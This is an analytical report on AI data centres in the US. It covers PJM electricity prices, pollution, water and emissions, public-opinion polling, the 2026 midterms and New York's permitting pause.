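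PJM's customers pay for power in two main ways. They buy energy, the electricity that plants generate from hour to hour. They also pay for capacity, a plant's availability at times of peak demand, through a reservation fee like the one ITIF described. PJM sets this fee at auction, based on a forecast of peak demand that includes unfinished data centres, plus a safety margin. All the winning plants in an area normally earn the same price, so if the forecast rises and few new plants can be ready in time, the price also rises for plants that have been running for decades.

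Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributed the whole first-quarter increase to data-centre demand. The figures in the April edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), published by Bowring's firm, make that hard to believe:

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
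| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | 73% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | 24% |
| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | 2% |
| Everything else | $1.68 | $2.39 | 1% |
| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | |

Capacity, the part of the price that depends on forecasts of data centres, accounts for about a quarter of the rise. Most of the rest was energy, and the monthly figures suggest that data centres were not the main reason energy became so expensive. In January the energy cost more than doubled, from $72 to $157, although PJM delivered less than 1% more electricity than in the previous January. By March it was $40, almost the same as a year before. Data centres run all year, so winter weather or fuel prices are a more likely cause of a spike that ended within three months. Data centres probably contributed something, because extra demand brings more expensive plants into use.

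The increase in capacity costs, $14 a megawatt-hour or 1.4 cents a kilowatt-hour, has lasted. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so it would pay roughly $12 more a month if its utility passed on the full increase. In March, when energy prices had settled, capacity accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining year-on-year increase.

*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reported the market monitor's finding that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. The monitor had published an estimate in January of the extra revenue that came from including data centres in PJM's peak forecast (Monitoring Analytics, *Market Monitor Report*, 2026). In July it cautioned that data centres had not caused all of the increase in capacity costs (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). It also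 attributed 9% of all wholesale costs so far in 2026 to data centres, according to *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). The two shares are fairly consistent, since capacity made up 17% of wholesale costs in the first half of the year, and nearly half of 17% is 8 or 9%.

### Real demand or bad forecasts?

According to Ostrovsky, some industry observers blame price rises in PJM on its forecasts rather than on data centres' actual power use. Their main evidence is Texas, where data-centre demand has also grown quickly but electricity pricing relies less on forecasts. Prices there rose in line with the national average, much less than in PJM. The comparison is suggestive, but Texas differs in other ways too. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modelled the ratio of data-centre demand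 to generating capacity in each region in 2030. It was below 0.1 in Texas, between 0.2 and 0.3 in Virginia, and close to 0.5 in Ireland. One of the researchers works at Meta, which builds data centres, but the ranking is plausible. A new campus in Texas adds less demand relative to the size of the system, so it might have raised prices less under any pricing rules.

Greene and Willey (2026) instead blame the market's design, arguing in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that PJM's customers have come to depend too heavily on short-term prices. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission points to rapid growth in demand, particularly from data centres, at a time when old power plants were closing and new ones were slow to arrive. Outright manipulation looks unlikely, since Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reported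 competitive results in the energy market for the first nine months of 2026.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Nearly everyone accepts that expected data centres raise the demand forecast, and that a higher forecast raises the capacity price in the bill. They disagree about whether the data centres will be built and whether households should pay in advance for the possibility. If PJM's forecast is too high, households are paying for data centres that nobody will build, rather than because the grid is short of power.

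In July's auction, the gap between the reserves PJM wanted and those it could buy widened, even though the price reached the maximum PJM allows and higher prices should attract new power plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy took this as proof that the system neither brings new plants online nor persuades customers to cut their use at peak times. In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

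Data centres have raised capacity charges for other customers in PJM, so the cost argument is well supported there, but the evidence does not extend to the whole country. Households' share of the increase is not trivial, though it is much smaller than headlines about a 76% jump suggest.

### Air pollution and the turn to on-site gas

On-site gas turbines let developers avoid the wait for a grid connection. Ostrovsky recounts that xAI used them to get its 140 MW data centre in Memphis running in 122 days. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

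On-site power has drawbacks, and most developers still prefer a grid connection. When one plant fails, a grid can draw on hundreds of others, but an isolated data centre needs its own spares, plus extra capacity to handle sudden swings in its computers' demand. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, so a 1 GW campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation will be a faster way to get power for the industry as a whole.

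xAI's turbines reportedly had no pollution controls. Nitrogen dioxide forms when fuel burns at high temperature, and the spike that the University of Tennessee researchers found in nearby neighbourhoods came after xAI installed the turbines.

That is good evidence that the air got worse when and where one would expect if the turbines were the cause. It is weaker evidence of how much they contributed, because vehicles and other industry also emit nitrogen dioxide, and weather can trap it near the ground. The analysis measured only pollution. To show that the turbines had made people sick, researchers would need long-term readings from upwind and downwind of the site, and medical records from the same neighbourhoods. The case for fitting pollution controls does not depend on that proof, since the gas's harmful effects are well established.

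Memphis is also unusual, because many data centres are far from large populations or take all their power from the grid, which causes pollution at power stations elsewhere. Their diesel backup generators are a smaller local source because they normally run only during tests and power cuts, while turbines that serve as a site's main supply run around the clock. Diesel is the dirtier fuel, however. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) lists emission factors showing that diesel burned without controls releases about 33 times as much nitrogen oxide, per unit of fuel energy, as natural gas burned in a small boiler.

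A data centre that generates its own electricity from gas puts less strain on the grid, so its neighbours are less likely to see higher bills but more likely to breathe its exhaust. A politician who demands only that data centres "bring their own power" could therefore make the air worse in places like Memphis.

### Noise and water

People who live near data centres also complain about noise, often a continuous hum from cooling fans. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report measurements of 40 to 59 decibels in nearby communities. American environmental guidance from 1974 puts the threshold for annoyance at 55 decibels outdoors and 45 indoors, averaged over day and night. The comparison is rough because most of the community readings were not averaged in the same way. Sustained noise at these levels can disturb sleep, and some studies link it to heart disease, but the evidence on data centres consists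 of a few site measurements. Nobody has systematically studied how many people the noise affects.

Water use depends heavily on how a site gets rid of its heat. Coolant flowing past the chips passes its heat to a second stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Some sites do this by evaporating water. Others use large fans to blow air over a closed loop, as in a car radiator. This method uses hardly any water but more electricity. Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that the water use of cooling equipment varies widely.

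Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the town supply, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because that water evaporates. A site with evaporative cooling withdraws more than it consumes, because it has to flush some water away before minerals build up in the pipes. In a dry place consumption usually matters more, because nobody downstream can reuse the water consumed.

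Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so a 1 GW campus running at full power would evaporate at most roughly 35,000 cubic metres (9 million gallons) a day, even if it shed all its heat this way. Americans each use roughly 80 gallons a day at home, so this equals the household use of more than 100,000 people. It is also about enough to irrigate a few thousand acres of farmland in the dry West.

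Such a campus would make little difference beside a large river, but in a small desert town that relies on a shrinking aquifer it could compete directly with homes and farms. A campus with a closed loop and dry fans would consume almost no water on site in either place, although the power stations supplying it might consume some. National totals are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular project is a problem. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid also conclude that pressure on water depends on the region and its infrastructure as well as the building's design.

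### Climate

The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. Data centres now account for less than 1% of all carbon dioxide emissions, and AI for only part of that.

Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite a much larger estimate, that data centres produce 2.5 to 3.7% of global greenhouse gas emissions, mostly through electricity use. Electricity alone cannot account for that much. Their table puts coal power at 2,089 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour. Even if coal had generated all of the 485 TWh that data centres used worldwide in 2025, the emissions would have been about 460 million tonnes, less than 1% of the more than 50 billion tonnes the world emits each year. The higher estimate must include other sources, such as manufacturing or a wider range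 of digital equipment, or be wrong.

AI's electricity is currently a little dirtier than average. Ostrovsky estimates that data centres get about 65% of their power from non-renewable sources, up from 60% in 2020, compared with 57% for the American grid. He attributes the rise to gas turbines, and it may reverse as more sites connect to the grid. These averages can mislead, because wind and solar farms usually can't produce more when a new data centre starts up, so the grid operator turns up a gas plant, or sometimes a coal plant. Researchers call the emissions from this extra generation "marginal" emissions, and Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid think they are the better measure of what a new data centre adds.

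The IEA's figure also depends on how fast the industry grows. Ostrovsky extrapolates to 100 GW of AI data centres in the United States by the end of the decade. If they ran at 60 to 80% of capacity on gas alone, at Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's figure of 885 pounds per megawatt-hour, they would emit roughly 210 to 280 million tonnes a year. That is most of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to emit five years later. The growth extrapolation and the all-gas assumption are both unlikely to hold completely, but the calculation shows that data centres' small share of emissions today may not stay small.

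AI could also cut emissions, as its defenders often point out. According to the IEA, well-documented uses, such as tuning industrial processes and managing power grids, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption and far more than data centres are likely to use. But the estimate depends on companies overcoming the barriers to adopting these tools, and the IEA found that energy companies lack the digital skills to do so. The IEA also calculated that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the saving.

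Koomey and Masanet, who have long studied computing and energy, go further and say that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower energy use in the long run. AI techniques that help a grid absorb wind power can also make oil cheaper to extract, and self-driving cars could draw passengers away from public transport. They would like researchers to measure energy use before and after real deployments instead of relying on broad thought experiments.

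Ostrovsky points out that many of the savings would come from traditional machine learning, which uses much smaller systems than the language models that drive most new construction. Slowing frontier AI development would leave most of those smaller systems available. It might delay benefits from faster scientific research, where the largest models show promise, but those benefits are harder to estimate.

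### Exaggeration and secrecy

Ostrovsky thinks popular accounts often overstate how much AI adds to most people's energy use, and Koomey and Masanet write that many recent assessments of AI's effects "lack rigor". The 76% headline and the 3.7% estimate both justify these criticisms. None of them dismisses the local harms, and Ostrovsky says air pollution and regional price increases are "beginning to materialize".

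Critics also fault the companies for publishing little about how much electricity their sites use. The IEA wants more systematic disclosure, and Koomey and Masanet say that missing data makes even AI's direct energy use uncertain. Researchers can use chip sales and electricity statistics to put an upper limit on the worldwide total, so companies are not hiding a climate impact many times larger than the estimates. Local effects are harder to check, because often only a campus's owner has the figures that would show whether it is draining an aquifer or will use as much power as it has requested from its utility.

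The same gap affects bills. PJM has to forecast demand years ahead from the plans that utilities and developers submit, and developers have little reason to request too small a connection. The IEA recommends more disclosure partly so that grid operators can match their spending to the data centres that are actually built.

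## What do people object to: the power, the bills or AI itself?

Most Americans oppose having a data centre built near them. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The survey sampled 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, a figure that has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

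In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in early June, reported by Volcovici and Lange, 64% disagreed that building data centres at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, 57% would oppose a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that 65% of about 3,200 adults opposed a local data centre the same month. It comes from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, which regards data centres as vital to American security.

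Some of the spread between 57% and 71% comes from the answer choices. Nearly everyone in Gallup's survey took a side, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) included the option of neither supporting nor opposing a data centre, and a quarter of respondents chose it.

### Support halved in about a year

Opinion was very different in 2025. The polling firm Change Research, which published *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), has asked registered voters about local data-centre construction three times. Its research arm, Embold, also ran a survey in August 2025 for Heatmap, a climate news site. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) uses that survey's result, published in September 2025, as its starting point.

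| Data centre in your area | March 2025 | August 2025 (Heatmap) | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 51% | 44% | 36% | 25–26% |
| Oppose | 26% | 42% | 52% | 65% |

Heatmap may have worded its question differently, but its result falls between the others. Opposition has kept growing since, from 49% in Annenberg's February and March survey to 61% in its next one, which covered 1,320 adults in June and July. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought data centres' costs outweighed their benefits went from 55% in October 2025 to 76% in August 2026, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*.

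Democrats are the most opposed, but usually at least half of Republicans are opposed too. The table also includes CBS exit polls from the November midterms and a survey of 1,000 adults by University of Massachusetts researchers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects the exit polls along with 145 others, and the researchers describe their survey in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026).

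| Oppose a local data centre | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| University of Massachusetts, August 2026 | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| CBS exit polls, November 2026 | 87% | 78% | 62% |

A repeat of a POLITICO poll in July found less opposition among both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53% of Harris voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home, against 33% of Trump voters. More than a third of people in the earlier round chose a neutral answer, so low opposition in that round does not mean that most Trump voters were in favour.

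People are also more opposed to a nearby data centre than to data centres in general. In an April 2026 Change Research poll, 53% of voters opposed building them across the country, 65% in their area and 73 to 74% on land near their home. A national slowdown therefore starts with less support than a local veto.

### Reasons people give

In April Gallup asked members of its survey panel who opposed a local data centre to explain why in their own words.

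| Reason for opposing | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Heavy use of resources, including water (18%) and energy (18%) | 50% |
| Quality of life, such as traffic, population growth and lost land | about 20% |
| Economic costs, such as higher bills, the cost of living and public subsidies | about 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| AI itself | most of the remaining answers |

The environment comes first here and AI last. Answers to other open-ended questions follow a similar order. In the Massachusetts survey, 28% of people raised environmental harm and 15% raised quality of life. In the University of Virginia survey, the words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

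When pollsters give people a list of concerns about data centres, electricity bills come first. In a TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters in late October, 23% chose higher electricity bills as their main worry, ahead of AI harms and strain on the grid at 15% each and water at 13%. OpenAI paid for that survey and has an interest in voters blaming their bills rather than its product, but polls with other sponsors had similar results. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reported that electricity prices and blackouts were the top concerns among 2,093 adults polled for POLITICO in January. In a survey of 6,872 voters covered by Fortune (2026), bills also led, with 67% citing them and about half citing the local environment.

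Both rankings could be right. People who say unprompted that a data centre uses too much electricity may be thinking of carbon, the grid or their own bill, and Gallup counts all of them under resources. A poll that lists "higher electricity bills" as an option counts people worried about their bills separately. When Pew asked about each effect separately, the results were nearly equal, with 39% saying data centres harm the environment and 38% saying they raise home energy costs, as quoted in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026).

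The order of objections also depends on which ones pollsters leave out. In July, Morning Consult asked voters how concerned they were about several effects of data centres, including bills, water, noise, subsidies and secret deals. It had no question about AI itself, so the poll can't show how many voters were concerned about AI.

To see which beliefs go with opposition, Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, had YouGov ask 1,000 Americans in November 2025 what a large data centre would do to their area. He then compared their answers with their support for it. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, including prices and pollution. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a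 data centre than those who expected higher ones, but that gap fell by about half once he accounted for their other beliefs.

This result is less informative than it looks, because somebody who dislikes a project for any reason will probably also say that it would reduce the area's "quality of life". Still, it is a reason not to assume that a fair electricity tariff would end the opposition.

### Are data centres a stand-in for AI?

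Brookings argues that data centres have become a way to express fears about AI. Residents cannot easily stop a company from releasing a model, but a data centre needs local permits, and they can attend the hearing.

The most direct evidence that people object to AI itself comes from a randomised survey experiment in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judged the other three on the pros and cons of the facility, but that with data centres they were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Ansolabehere had concluded the opposite from his November 2025 survey, that Americans judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. Both conclusions could have been right at the time, since opinion was almost evenly balanced in his survey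 and had turned hostile by the following summer.

Annenberg's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people oppose data centres mainly because they fear AI. Opposition to local data centres rose 12 percentage points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 42% and then 39%. Among heavy AI users, 29% expected harm, against 54% of people who never used AI, yet 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a local data centre. If fear of AI were the main cause, opposition should differ much more between the two groups.

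Mentioning AI in the question also made little difference. Change Research told some voters that data centres power technologies such as AI, and told others only that they store and process data. Nationally, opposition was 55% with the first wording and 51% with the second, and at local level it hardly differed. By April, though, many people probably thought of AI whether or not the question mentioned it.

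Distrust of AI probably makes the anger worse but does not explain who is angry. It seems to matter more among young people. Annenberg found that opposition was highest, at 70%, among adults under 30. In the POLITICO poll, people aged 18 to 24 were most concerned about job losses, while every other age group put electricity first.

Objections to AI itself also go well beyond safety campaigners' fear of losing control of a powerful system. In the survey that Fortune covered, 59% of voters objected that the gains from AI would go mostly to big companies. Annenberg's respondents expected the worst effects on privacy, children's safety online and jobs. A German experiment, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, found that people much preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of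 a substantial rise in electricity prices. A government could address most of these worries without slowing anything down.

People do fear that outcome when pollsters ask about it. In January 2026, 69% of Americans thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful and 17% mostly beneficial, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a slide deck for the climate coalition America Is All In. In the same deck, 57% said AI was advancing too fast. Although many people share the safety concern, AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues in importance, but it was climbing faster than any other.

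### Rules or a moratorium?

Two polls taken within a fortnight in July 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, 23% of voters wanted to halt data-centre construction, compared with 66% in the other.

The first is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The second is from Oregon, where the firm DHM Research paid for its own survey. *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reported the results. A third poll, *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, helps to explain the gap.

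| Poll | Sample | What voters could choose | For a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ARI, 17–19 July | 2,202 registered voters | Clear rules, a moratorium on all new data centres, neither, or not sure | 23% |
| DHM Research, 23–28 July | 600 Oregon voters | For or against a temporary block on new AI data centres | 66% |
| Center for American Progress, spring | National | Whether to support a mandatory pause on new AI data centres | 58% |

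The ARI question made people choose between rules and a moratorium, and 57% picked rules. Oregon voters judged a moratorium by itself, so someone who would accept either policy would have said yes. The same opinions could produce both results. If 66% of voters would accept a moratorium, and about two-thirds of those would prefer good rules, that leaves 23% who would choose the moratorium.

The wording of the questions pushes answers in the same direction. ARI's rules option promised transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher bills, "while allowing responsible data centers to be built". The alternative was a halt to all new data centres, with no reason or end date given. The Oregon block was temporary. The Center for American Progress described a pause that would last until the effects on electricity prices, the environment, jobs and society had been addressed,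 which gives nearly every opponent a reason to agree.

Party labels matter as well. When the Center for American Progress told people that "some Democrats" were proposing the pause, 95% of Harris voters backed it, against 22% of Trump voters. Support for the Oregon question was 77% among Democrats and 51% among Republicans. The populations are different, but the Democratic label probably reduced Republican support for the pause a good deal. In the POLITICO poll, support for building data centres fell from 49% to 28% among Harris voters when the question described it as President Trump's push to develop AI. That version mentioned both Trump and AI, so it's unclear how much of the drop was due to each.

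The forced choice is the more useful guide for anyone who wants a slowdown, because legislators also have to choose. ARI asked a follow-up question about a project whose owner disclosed its electricity use, paid for all the grid equipment it needed and went through a public review. About 58% of voters would let it go ahead and 24% would still stop it. That 24% seem to oppose new data centres on almost any terms. The University of Virginia researchers found something similar when they asked non-supporters what tax rebate would buy their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% of non-supporters, or about 18% of the whole sample, wanted more than $1 million.

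Local votes give less support to the idea that people prefer rules to bans. Lundry, who tracked the 47 local data-centre measures on ballots in November, found that moratoriums, all in Maine, won with an average of 74%, while measures that only changed a planning procedure averaged 51%. The procedural measures didn't mention data centres, so voters may not have seen the connection. No town offered voters both rules and a ban, and residents were already angry in most of the towns that held votes.

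### What clean power does to opposition

Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, has paid for two polls in which voters opposed or supported data centres depending on how they were powered. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a survey of 5,428 people early in the year, found that voters opposed nearby data centres powered by fossil fuels by 16 points but supported those powered by clean energy by 25. Half of Trump voters supported the ones powered by clean energy, according to the firm's later slide deck.

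The second is Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a survey of 1,003 registered voters in April. When asked simply about a data centre in their community, 35% supported it and 44% opposed it. When the question specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters outnumbered opponents by 31 points, a swing of 40 points. The people who changed their minds were mostly Democratic women, liberal Democrats and college-educated voters, the groups most likely to make an environmental argument. Clean power also raised the share expecting a good effect or none on their utility bills from 35% to 53%.

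The swing is probably real, but the size of the final majority depends on the starting point. In the same month, Change Research found local opposition 40 points ahead of support, while Global Strategy Group found it only 9 points ahead. A 40-point swing from the Change Research figure would produce a tie. Opposition has grown since then, and the question assumed that the promise of clean power was true. Many voters would doubt it, because they trust technology companies less than almost anyone else to protect communities from data centres. In rural counties that have already fought over a project, a majority supported a clean-powered site, but support was lower than elsewhere.

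Objections about water follow a similar pattern. The Rainey Center found a net shift of 31 points towards data centres when it told voters that modern ones recycle their water, though only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough.

A slowdown that rests on the environmental argument therefore depends on the environmental problems remaining unfixed. Its supporters object to gas turbines, dry wells and hot exhaust, all of which companies can fix. A company that fixed them would satisfy many of the people who now want to stop it, and could then train whatever model it liked. Until then, the argument may delay companies, and the expense of the fixes may deter some. But the environmentally minded people on whom the campaign depends are the most likely to drop their opposition once the problems are fixed.

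The cost argument has the same weakness, since a company can remove the objection by covering the cost. POLITICO's pollsters found that support among people open to a local data centre halved if it added $10 to monthly bills. At $25, 39% still supported it and 48% opposed it. The $10 figure is close to the roughly $12 a month that higher capacity charges could add for a household in the mid-Atlantic grid region, so the worry is realistic there. In the Center for American Progress poll, 70% supported making AI companies pay the full cost of their power, more than the 58% who supported a pause. People like clean data centres, but adding a clean-energy requirement to the payment rule cut support to 58%, mainly because fewer Trump voters and swing voters supported it.

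### Which argument persuades people?

People's support for a policy does not show which argument persuaded them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to see the safety, environmental or cost argument, then asking everyone the same question about slowing AI. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest evidence on this question is in Blue Rose Research's March slide deck, which tested messages that a Democratic candidate for governor might use about AI. The most effective message promised that people, not machines, would make important decisions about healthcare, jobs and legal rights, and it raised support by 1.9 points. Messages about protection from AI scams and deepfakes raised it by 1.7 points, and messages about rules to protect children by 1.3. A message that data centres were raising utility bills and polluting the air raised support by 0.6 points,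 as did one about projects that shift costs onto communities.

This suggests that arguments about AI could work better than arguments about data centres, but the evidence is weak. The firm measured support for a candidate, not for limits on AI. The data-centre message combined bills, pollution and an attack on Trump's billionaire donors, so its poor result can't be attributed to any one of them. The winning message was about accountability in everyday decisions, not superintelligence.

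Messages about electricity costs can persuade voters when they do not mention data centres. The Center for American Progress tested such messages, and the strongest, a promise of immediate relief, moved the vote for the House of Representatives 1.8 points towards Democrats. Voters may find data centres a less convincing issue than the bill itself.

In a single DHM survey in Oregon, 66% supported a temporary block on AI data centres and 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models. Testing would be expected to get more support, because it sounds cheaper and less drastic than a building ban. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that voters will accept limits on AI only if those limits are presented as an electricity issue.

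### Did data centres move votes in November 2026?

Lundry tracked 47 local measures put to a public vote. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The Massachusetts researchers cite Ballotpedia's shorter list, in which that side won 40 of 41.

It is much less certain that the issue changed votes for Congress and governor. In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and in the AP Voter Poll about a quarter called data centres crucial. But only 3% of the voters TrueDot surveyed named them as the most important issue, ranking them fourteenth of fifteen issues, and an NBC poll in October also found 3%.

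An experiment in TrueDot's survey explains much of the disagreement. The survey asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the "how much" question only to people who said yes. In that half, the figure was 33%. Most exit polls use the first format, which encourages people to give some credit to anything the pollster mentions. The lower figure is probably more accurate, though it still includes people who would have voted the same way regardless.

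NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research survey released by Climate Power. Voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on data centres by 21 points, after neither party had led in August. They also blamed data centres more than oil companies or Trump for making energy prices worse. However, a party can lead on an issue because its voters approve of the party generally, and Climate Power wants Democrats to believe that clean energy wins elections.

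Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), however, reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine, which favours free markets and data centres, still argues that the issue mattered, because by then Republicans had also turned against data centres and Democrats could no longer stand out. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue. Neither explanation has been properly tested.

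Party loyalty would have limited any effect of data centres on the elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed them and still voted mainly for Republicans. No study has yet separated the effect of data centres from the effects of high prices and an unpopular president, and this would be hard to do because Democrats won so widely.

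Politicians' behaviour changed more clearly than the vote did. Campaigns spent over $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats spending more than three times as much as Republicans, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor it covered, 32 supported tighter regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Wisconsin's governor-elect, the Democrat David Crowley, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked his position, then supported one.

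## What have states, cities and other countries done, and on what grounds?

In July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause the building of large data centres, by order of its governor, Kathy Hochul. The legislature had passed a stricter pause in June, but she left it unsigned, and its supporters were still pressing her to sign it in December. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands restricted data centres years earlier, so their experience shows what tends to follow. All of these governments acted over some mixture of electricity, money, land, water and climate, and none gave the dangers of AI as a reason.

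### The bill New York's legislature passed

In February 2026, Democratic legislators in New York proposed a three-year freeze on both state and local approvals for data centres (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). On 4 June, both chambers passed the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), which limited the freeze to one year and a single state agency.

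The act defines a large data centre as one with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. For a year after it takes effect, the Department of Environmental Conservation, which handles state permits for air pollution and water use, could give such a site "no permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval". Projects that had started construction by then could continue, and owners could still renew or modify existing permits. The act also exempts sites that public research institutions control and use for research, but not private AI companies' research sites.

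Most of the act would outlast the freeze. Utilities would have to put large data centres in a rate class of their own and charge that class the whole cost of serving it. Any data centre of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Burns (2026) pointed out in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that this rule could affect sites that are already running. Owners of new large sites would have to hold a public hearing before getting a permit. They would also have to pay for improvements in the host town, such as heat pumps, solar panels or drinking-water works.

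The Department of Environmental Conservation would meanwhile study the industry's use of electricity, water and farmland, its greenhouse gases and air pollution, its electronic waste and the public subsidies it receives. The act specifies that the study should also cover noise at regular intervals from a site's property line to half a mile away. The freeze would last 12 months but the study could take 18, so the department could be issuing permits again six months before it had worked out what to require of applicants.

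Artificial intelligence does not appear in the act's eleven pages, so a campus training frontier models and a web-hosting company with the same peak demand would face the same rules. The sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, argued that technology should not "drive up our energy bills or exhaust our natural resources and increase pollution", according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The environmental group Food & Water Watch (2026) and its allies wrote to Hochul on 13 July, calling data centres "one of the worst affordability and environmental threats confronting New York".

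### The governor's order

Hochul had previously said that data centres were a matter for towns, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. On 14 July, in the middle of her re-election campaign, she signed Executive Order No. 62 without acting on the legislature's bill. Her staff said that the bill was complicated and that the order was the fastest way to act while negotiations continued, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

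The order covers sites that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. This threshold is higher than the bill's and lets some contested projects through. DataBank is planning a 15 MW expansion in the suburbs north of New York City, and its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) that the whole site would still be under 50 MW. A new site the size of GPT-4's 22 MW training cluster would come under the bill but not the order. The campuses that train today's frontier models are far above both thresholds.

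The order also holds up fewer kinds of permit than the bill would. It applies to discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects. Developers can still use registrations and general permits, which leave officials little choice, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), another law firm's note to clients. The bill would block registrations too. Neither measure stops a town from issuing its own approvals.

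| | Legislature's bill | Governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What it freezes | All approvals from the state environment department | That department's discretionary permits |
| Length | One year after taking effect | Until the state finishes an environmental study |
| Projects that can continue | Those already under construction | Those with a complete application before 14 July |
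| Exempt uses | Research at sites that public institutions control | Manufacturing, research, education and medical care |

The order's exemptions include Empire AI, a computing consortium that Hochul launched to support AI research in the public interest. Exempting it would be a strange choice if the order were meant to slow AI, although academic computing is very different from a frontier company's campus.

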